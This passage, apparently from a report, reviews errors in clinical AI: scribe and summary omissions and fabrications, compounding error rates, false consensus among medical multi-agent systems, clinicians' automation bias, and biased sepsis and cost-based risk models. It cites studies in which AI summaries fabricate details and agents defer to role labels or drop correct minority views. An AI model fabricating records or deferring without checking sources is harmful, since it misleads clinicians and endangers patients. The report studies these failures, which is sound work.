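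In one visit, the patient said in Spanish that he did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in his right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. In another visit, the clinician asked about black or bloody stools, but the interpreter asked only about blood. The patient answered no, and both scribes recorded that he had denied black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the stomach. A later doctor would think someone had already asked him about black stools and would have no reason to ask again.

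Rabotin and colleagues note that these unsupported denials could be classed as fabrications, which would reduce the counts to 9 and 11. The scribes had audio in both languages and sometimes recovered what the interpreter had left out, as when one correctly recorded a child's wheezing. Mistakes in translating patients' words spread far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in translating clinicians' words (3 and 2 out of 10). The study used only 20 scripted mistakes and software from August 2025, so it is better evidence of how errors can spread than of how often they do.

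Chart summaries can lose information even when the source is correct. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, San Diego, analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries from Epic's built-in tool. The comments included 46 reports of missing information and 5 of fabricated or wrong information. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised.

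Some of those gaps arose because the tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could process only 8,192 tokens (units of text, roughly word fragments), including its own output. Newer models accept far more. But the model had received the transplant assessment, so a larger limit would not necessarily have prevented that omission. Kahl and colleagues note that missing information is harder to detect than fabrication, so omissions may make up an even larger share of all errors than of the reported ones.

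### Stanford's discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital, so an error in it can spread widely. Stanford built an LLM-based tool, MedAgentBrief, to draft the main part of the summary. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of the tool, from 1 August to 11 October 2025, in a 24-bed unit. Every morning, 11 physicians received drafts by email, which they could ignore.

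The tool drafted a new discharge summary each night from the patient's notes. It produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text for 219 of those discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm even if nobody edited them.

*MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, breaks down the other 12. Physicians thought one was likely to cause moderate harm and 11 could cause mild harm, though they considered it unlikely in 9 of the 11. (The university's article gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.) In the most serious case, the draft correctly stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because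 of an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

That case shows how an omission can make a true sentence misleading. A family doctor who read it might think that the infection still needed treatment, and might stop the tablets once it seemed to have cleared. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study as saying that the drafts also tended to omit plans for stable long-term conditions, doubt about the diagnosis, and proper emphasis on details they did mention. Omitting doubt seems the most likely to cause trouble later. If "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in the summary, the next doctor has no reason to consider another diagnosis.

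The pilot is encouraging, but its results probably overstate the tool's performance. Physicians chose which summaries to rate, and only 12 of the 100 they rated were among the 165 they had decided not to use. The unit's patients were also less severely ill than those in many other units. The raters knew the patients, and the study concluded that doctors could identify the omissions during review, which a family doctor who wasn't there could not do. If a hospital note was wrong, a draft that repeated the error would look accurate unless the physician happened to know the note was wrong.

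The 2% is also very low compared with Stanford's estimate for ChatEHR, an average of 0.73 fabrications per summary. The two tools differ, and busy physicians filling in a feedback form will probably notice fewer unsupported claims than evaluators who look for them.

Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in use for another six months and turned it off in April 2026, before its EHR supplier introduced a similar tool. The pilot's results don't automatically apply to the replacement. In England, Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals have used a different tool for discharge letters since August 2025, and it is due for national rollout. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that two doctors' organisations want more evidence of its safety first.

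People also make such errors. *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* (Pharmacy Business) reports a survey of mistakes and gaps that patients had found. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated records, raters identified 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries and 12 in clinicians' summaries. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), an LLM built into the EHR produced summaries that were at least as complete as physicians' own but contained more fabrications. AI summaries should therefore be compared with clinicians' summaries rather than with a perfect record. The stronger reason for concern is that software can write and reuse far more text than people can, and can do so before anyone has read it.

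### What ten steps at 98% add up to

Small error rates add up over a course of care, as they do over the checkpoints of a PhysicianBench task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* gives a realistic starting rate of about 2%. In its tests on medication histories, a scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items wrongly. In one case, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

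Suppose that Ruth's care over a year involves ten steps, such as notes, summaries and renewals, and that each is correct 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

Out of 1,000 patients like Ruth, about 183 would have at least one error. Many of those errors would be trivial, and the calculation doesn't account for later steps correcting earlier errors.

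In practice, the steps are rarely independent, because later steps draw on earlier entries. If all the errors were copied from a single faulty entry at the start, 98% of patients would have no errors and the other 2% would have the same error ten times. Fewer patients would be affected, but comparing the ten documents would never reveal the error because they would all match.

The value of a second opinion also depends on its independence from the first. If one in ten patients like Ruth has diabetes, and the diagnosis appears in the notes of 98% of those who have it and 2% of those who don't, then 1,000 patients would have 98 correct entries and 18 false ones. About 84% of the patients with the entry would have diabetes.

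| What the next doctor finds | Chance that the patient has diabetes |
|---|---|
| One entry | 84% |
| Three entries from three independent assessments | More than 99.99% |
| Three entries, two of them copied from the first | 84% |

In each of the last two rows, the doctor sees three documents that agree. She needs to know the history of those documents to judge whether the second and third add any evidence, and most records don't make that history easy to see.

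### When AI agents agree with one another

Some developers try to catch errors by having several AI agents discuss a case, as specialists would in a meeting. Each agent takes a role, such as radiologist or surgeon, and the system combines their views into one answer. However, the agents may all be relying on the same mistaken reading.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six medical multi-agent systems. They closely studied 720 of 3,600 logs of agents' discussions and defined ten kinds of failure. They then had an AI auditor look for these failures in 14,400 cases. The cases combined the six systems with six sets of medical questions, three using text and three using medical images, and with four model settings for each of these two types.

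In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or described an image feature that the source did not support. One agent looking at a pathology image mistook the label beside the specimen for a surgical clamp but still chose the right answer. The other agents built on its description of a surgical scene, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated an earlier view during discussion instead of re-examining the source. In 28.76%, the system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it. These roles are only labels in a prompt, so an agent called "Radiology" has no training that the others lack. In 5.11% of cases, the system dropped a correct minority view. For example, one agent correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two others called them normal, and the system adopted their view.

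An agent that repeats a correct view does no harm, so the 98.42% is weak evidence about safety. The 5.11% is more informative because it counts cases where the right answer was available and the system lost it. Some rates may be too high because the auditor flagged failures somewhat too readily. When medical experts checked 400 of its judgements, they found 48 false alarms and 6 missed failures.

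Zhu and colleagues also report that undue deference to roles rose from 35.30% when the systems first combined the agents' views to 68.75% in the third round. Longer discussion may have made the agents more deferential, but later rounds probably also contain more difficult cases, on which the agents had not yet agreed, and that alone could raise the rate.

The tests used benchmark questions without real patient histories or EHRs, and the discussions improved accuracy in some combinations and lowered it in others. A hospital therefore can't assume that five agents are safer than one. If it uses several, it should let doctors see the disagreements and check whether each agent read the original data or only the previous agent's account of it.

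### Stopping an error and removing its copies

The most direct countermeasure is to link every statement to its source. If Ruth's summary lists diabetes, her doctor should be able to click on it and see the nurse's note. MedAgentBrief added these citations to reduce fabrications. A link helps most if it leads to the original evidence, such as a blood test, because a link to another summary only shows the doctor an earlier copy. A link to the nurse's note would not have exposed the nurse's mistake, since the note does list diabetes. Links also can't show what a summary leaves out. A separate program could catch some omissions by listing allergies, abnormal results and changes of medicine that are in the record but missing from the summary. It would still miss Ruth's faintness, which was never recorded.

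Labels on AI-written text help people trace an error. The London patient learned from the label in his record where the false diagnosis had come from, but only after the invitation had arrived. A label can disappear when someone copies a diagnosis into a list, or when a program passes on the diagnosis code without it. FHIR can record who or what created an item and from which sources, but this helps only if the receiving program keeps that information. The label should also show whether a person has reviewed the text, since a draft needs more caution than a corrected note.

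Checks against the original data can find errors that links and labels miss. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare an agent's stated findings with the case material before considering its conclusion. If a finding is wrong, they recommend rerunning the system with corrected facts, because further discussion would start from the same mistake. For scribes, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends checking for predictable errors, such as a statement attributed to the wrong speaker or one that the patient later corrected. Simple software could also flag a new diagnosis of diabetes in a patient with no abnormal blood-sugar result and no diabetes medicine.

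Such checks take time, which these tools are supposed to save. In the Stanford pilot, the largest saving was about three minutes per summary, so a physician who opened every source might save nothing. AHRQ also warns that reviewers tend to become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Sometimes the original no longer exists, for example if the clinic has deleted the recording of the visit.

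Once someone finds an error, the clinic has to correct every copy. Ruth's doctor could remove diabetes from her problem list, but the nurse's signed note would still contain it, and an LLM that read the note the next day could put it back into a summary. The correction therefore has to be in a form that software will recognise. FHIR lets staff mark a diagnosis as refuted or entered in error, and a summarising tool could be set to give that mark priority over older notes. If an agent keeps its own memory of Ruth, that memory would need the same correction.

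Other organisations may hold copies too, including the screening service, Ruth's insurer and any chatbot to which she has connected her record. If a developer has trained a model on the record, correcting the record won't change that model. In the US, HIPAA lets patients ask for an amendment. If the clinic agrees, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people Ruth names and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to her detriment. Finding them is much easier if the clinic keeps a log of where each item went.

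Correcting an omission is different from correcting a false entry, because there are no false copies to withdraw. When Ruth tells her doctor about the faintness, adding it to the record will prevent the same mistake at the next renewal, but it won't change the renewal already sent. Someone also has to review the clinic's decisions since her visit to the nurse and call her if she is still taking the same dose.

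## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

The clinicians who approve AI output are supposed to catch its errors before they reach a patient, but in experiments they often do not. They accept advice that conflicts with the images or results in front of them, and they overlook problems that the system did not flag. Yet in a large trial of breast screening, doctors detected more cancers with AI than without it. These findings are compatible because the overall effect depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on what clinicians do when it is.

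### Wrong advice and missing flags

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, commission and omission (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

Ruth's doctor would make an error of commission if her renewal agent relied on an old potassium result instead of last month's 5.8 and he signed the order without opening the results. He would make an error of omission if the agent's summary left out her faintness and he therefore didn't ask about it.

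Clinicians missed software's mistakes long before LLMs. Many machines that record the heart's electrical activity also print a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study of cases in which the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians caught about three in four errors, a higher share than in most of the experiments with newer systems.

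### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the breast looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

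According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, inexperienced mammogram readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice but had only five people.

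The researchers, not an AI system, chose the suggested categories and displayed them in a realistic interface with heatmaps. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The study also compares results with right and wrong advice but doesn't compare either with unaided reading, so the fall of almost 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

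In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

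The researchers deliberately trained real models to make biased predictions. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 11.3-point loss is much smaller than the loss in the mammography experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The 11.3 points are a loss compared with unaided work, and the biased models were not wrong about every patient, since some patients that age do have pneumonia.

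Both experiments mainly test commission. The most direct evidence on omission comes from an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez reviews. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cases with the prompts. The readers evidently took the lack of a prompt to mean there was little to find. The study is small, and the researchers chose an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

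LLM advice can mislead doctors too, even when they have studied its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM. One group received the LLM's normal suggestions. The researchers planted serious clinical errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately.

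Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey on 15 invented breast cases. The trainees read descriptions of the scans, not the scans themselves, with a simulated "AI estimated malignancy risk". An LLM wrote the cases and the risk figures, and two radiologists edited them. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Senior trainees did almost as well with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a correct one (90.7%).

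That study suggests that noticing an error is not enough. When trainees rated the findings correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still recommended the next step that fitted the estimate 19.4% of the time. The starkest result was for cancers, where junior trainees' correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%, but each percentage is based on only 25 answers.

| Study | Who took part | Source of the wrong advice | Correct answers |
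|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated: categories chosen by the researchers | Inexperienced readers: 79.7% with right advice, 19.8% with wrong |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Real models trained to be biased | 73.0% unaided, about 62% with the biased models |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 breast-screening readers | AI prompts that missed cancers | Missed cancers: 71% found unaided, 39% with AI |
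| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 trainee radiologists | Simulated: risk figures from an LLM, edited by radiologists | Junior trainees: 77.3% with right advice, 45.3% with wrong |

These experiments are good evidence that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not of how often they follow it in a clinic, where errors are rarer, patients are real, and a doctor can order another test or ask a colleague.

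### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Of the factors that might lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, inexperience has the most evidence. In both breast-imaging experiments, the least experienced readers followed wrong advice most often. This is a concern because hospitals may be tempted to have junior staff check AI output. Experience protects only partially, though, since even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

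People also seem to defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This could help explain why AI does well in some tasks and badly in others. A doctor can check a box drawn around a possible polyp by looking inside it, but to check a proposed diagnosis she has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one herself. Sánchez suggests this explanation, but notes that the trials did not test it.

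Time pressure is another likely cause. Van Zyl cites 2025 reviews that found automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. The experiments above do not isolate the effect of time pressure, and the trainees in the Turkish study had no time limit.

The timing of the AI's answer may also affect whether clinicians catch its mistakes. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, NHS guidance based partly on interviews, argues that clinicians who see the answer early may stop looking for evidence against it. If so, the risk is especially high with A2 systems, because the order is already complete when the doctor first sees it.

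A more speculative cause is that LLMs write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, which may make doctors trust them more. Sánchez calls this idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is also some evidence that the problem isn't specific to AI. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

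### How often can the AI be wrong and still help?

A system that misleads clinicians when it is wrong may still improve their decisions overall. Whether it does depends on four quantities:

- *e*, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong
- *a0*, the clinician's accuracy without AI
- *a1*, the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right
- *a2*, the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong

The AI is right in a share 1 − *e* of cases, so the clinician's average accuracy with AI is (1 − *e*) × *a1* + *e* × *a2*. This can be rewritten as *a1* − *e* × (*a1* − *a2*). The AI helps if this is greater than *a0*, which means that

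*e* < (*a1* − *a0*) / (*a1* − *a2*)

For inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment, *a1* was 79.7% and *a2* was 19.8%. The experiment did not measure *a0*, but suppose it was 70%. The limit is then (79.7 − 70) / (79.7 − 19.8) = 9.7 / 59.9, or about 16%. An AI system would help these readers on average only if it was wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, they would get about 62% right, compared with the assumed 70% without AI.

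The answer depends heavily on the assumed figure:

| Assumed accuracy without AI | Highest tolerable error rate, inexperienced readers | Highest tolerable error rate, very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 47% |
| 70% | 16% | 33% |
| 75% | 8% | 20% |

If the experienced readers were only as accurate without AI as the less experienced ones, they could tolerate a system that is wrong about twice as often before it made them less accurate, because they catch more of its errors. But they are probably more accurate without AI, which lowers the error rate they can tolerate. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its own clinicians are without AI before it can say whether a system helps them.

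The respiratory failure trial measured all the terms, at least roughly. The standard model added 2.9 points and the biased ones subtracted 11.3, so the limit is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. Neither kind of model was always right or always wrong, so the 20% is the share of patients for whom the model behaves like the biased versions, rather than the share for whom it is wrong.

The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest. The AI does less damage than the formula implies if it fails mostly on cases that doctors would also have got wrong, and more if it fails mostly on easy ones. The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If losing a correct decision to bad advice does three times as much harm as gaining one from good advice does good, the limit in the example with 70% unaided accuracy falls from 16% to about 6%.

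The quantities can also change. If clinicians check less carefully as a system improves, *a2* falls along with *e*, and some of the benefit disappears.

A randomised trial avoids these assumptions by measuring the overall result. The largest one, MASAI, assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but screening with AI support found more cancers overall. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

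AI advice can also help with broader diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. The patients were simulated, and the result depends on how often the tool was right about the chosen cases.

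### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. Health Education England distinguishes "aversion bias", general scepticism towards AI even when it has tested well, from "rejection bias", dismissing a particular recommendation because it contradicts the clinician's intuition. If Ruth's agent correctly flags her potassium of 5.8 and her doctor renews the tablets because she has always been fine on them, the harm is the same as if the agent had missed the result.

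*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) may show this on a larger scale. In this trial, fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who could use it.

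The trial did not measure why the clinicians gained so little from GPT-4. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, while others may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. Each problem would need a different remedy. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

In alert fatigue, a more familiar form of the problem, clinicians who see too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones too. In an outside evaluation of a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals used, only 12% of the alerts were correct. Staff would have seen about seven false alarms for each true one, and would usually have been right to doubt an alert.

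Health Education England recommends careful calibration, which largely means choosing the level of certainty required for an alert. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more patients. The eye-tracking study suggests that clinicians may then also look less carefully at patients without an alert. A hospital that raises its threshold should therefore check whether staff are missing more of the unflagged cases.

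This also makes it hard to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the AI. If a doctor overrides 1% of recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the doctor may not be reading them. A high override rate may mean careful review or alert fatigue. The 91% agreement in Utah's first pilot is ambiguous in the same way. Sánchez suggests studying override rates together with clinical audits that check whether each decision was right.

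### Do explanations help?

Many developers and regulators hope that clinicians will catch more errors if they are shown an explanation of the system's output. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some heatmaps should have made the bias clear, for example by highlighting signs of low bone density, which are related to a patient's age but not to pneumonia.

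With the heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points instead of 11.3, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives hospitals no good reason to count on one. Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

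*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

Explanations may make mistakes harder to catch, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could increase a doctor's trust in it. Sánchez notes that heatmaps and similar methods are approximations that software calculates after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Links to the source seem more promising. Ruth's doctor learns more from the date beside her potassium result than from a paragraph about why the agent considers renewal safe.

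### Does using AI weaken clinicians' skills?

A reviewer who loses the skill to do a task will also find it harder to spot errors in it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In one trial, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

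Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after the centres had introduced it into routine work. As Sánchez reports, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a difference of about 60 patients per 1,000.

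Van Zyl calls this result the clearest real-world demonstration that constant AI support can worsen performance without it, and takes it as a warning for psychologists. Sánchez treats it as an early signal, which is the better-supported reading because the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same six months. Changes in the season, the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed to the decline. The patients whom doctors examined without the software once it was in routine use may also have differed from the earlier ones. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences.

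Even if AI caused the decline, doctors who had got used to prompts may have paid less attention without them rather than lost skill, and they might recover quickly if someone pointed this out. Three months of follow-up can't show whether the effect lasts. The study is also weak evidence about tasks such as renewing prescriptions, for which nobody has done a comparable study.

Trainees may face a different risk, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* calls "never-skilling". A student who always asks an LLM why a patient is breathless may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. This is plausible, but there is still little direct evidence that trainees' clinical skills suffer in this way.

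### What might make review work better

One remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Health Education England recommends this partly because a doctor who has already formed a view will notice a disagreement. Similarly, in NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram independently.

The evidence that clinicians are protected from the AI's mistakes by judging a case before seeing its answer is mostly indirect. In a study by Cîrlig and colleagues (2026), described by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then with AI. They changed their final category in only 9.7% of readings. But the study had no comparison in which they saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show that the order protected them. When their confidence changed but their category didn't, they usually said the reason was trust in the AI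 rather than a second look at the image. Health Education England warns that clinicians may be more likely to reject good advice if it arrives late.

If Ruth's doctor had to decide on every renewal before seeing the agent's draft, the agent would save him little work beyond the typing. The clinic could require him to decide first only for riskier drugs, or for a random sample of requests.

Another option is to show how uncertain the system is, and Dratsch proposed displaying the probability of each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for LLM advice and the design of a randomised trial to test it with 72 AI-trained physicians. This version shows the model's usual accuracy alongside a colour that indicates confidence in the particular case. The colour can help only if confidence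 is lower when the model is wrong, and LLMs often express high confidence whether they are right or wrong. A clinic should check this on past cases, because a green signal beside a wrong answer could be worse than no signal. The signal also can't reveal omissions, because a symptom left out of the summary has no score.

Physicians in the trial of LLM advice followed planted errors even after the 20-hour training course. All of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Clinicians need to know that these biases exist, but a hospital shouldn't treat a training certificate as proof that someone will catch mistakes.

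A hospital could also test its reviewers by planting errors. The software would occasionally prepare a wrong order, record whether the doctor noticed, and block the order if the doctor signed it. This would measure *a2*, the quantity in the formula that hospitals are least likely to know. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review evaluates this as a safeguard in routine care. The block would have to work every time, and doctors who know about the test may start to reject good advice. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

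There is equally little direct evidence for protected review time, but the time needed can be estimated. At the rates in Utah's first pilot, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. Reviewing them would take a doctor 24 hours at two minutes each, or six hours at 30 seconds each. A clinic that schedules only six hours shouldn't assume that the doctor has opened the laboratory results each time.

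## Why can a system that tested well fail in real care?

Clinicians have more mistakes to catch when the system is wrong more often, and a hospital usually takes the error rate from tests on patients elsewhere. That rate can be too low for several reasons. The developer may have trained the model to predict something easy to measure instead of what matters to patients. The hospital's patients or record-keeping may differ from those in the test. Patients, clinical practice and software can also change after launch. Once staff act on the predictions, their actions affect later records, which makes those records a poor basis for judging the model.

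### A sepsis alert that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Epic built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and warns staff when the score reaches a threshold. The company developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

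*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table, calculated from the study's totals, shows the results at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

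| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the test catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 83%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which is why this report used the alert earlier as an example of alert fatigue. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff had reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

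Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they turn the model on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 843 cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so Epic's reply doesn't explain the gap between 0.63 and the company's own figures.

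Epic also argued that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics and whom staff might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients without an alert still got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The alert therefore identified about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whom staff were slow to treat, and staff would have had to deal with 38 flagged stays for each patient it identified.

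### When the target stands for something else

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. They also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

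That second choice can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 11:50 and orders a blood test, the score jumps at 11:55, and she orders antibiotics at noon. If sepsis officially begins at noon, the jump counts as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team removed the scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over when sepsis starts and who has it. The Michigan definition is more useful for a hospital that wants to find the patients its doctors are missing.

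Cost is another convenient target for a model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. The score was supposed to reflect complex health needs, but the model predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

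Suppose Ruth and her neighbour have the same illnesses, but the neighbour can't get time off work to see a doctor. The neighbour's care costs less, so the model gives her a lower score, which may be an accurate forecast of spending. Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the model gave them lower scores as a group.

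The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

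Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem because they could compare the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressures. A better test of how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed it. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost. This change did not need a new kind of model, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

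### One model in four health systems

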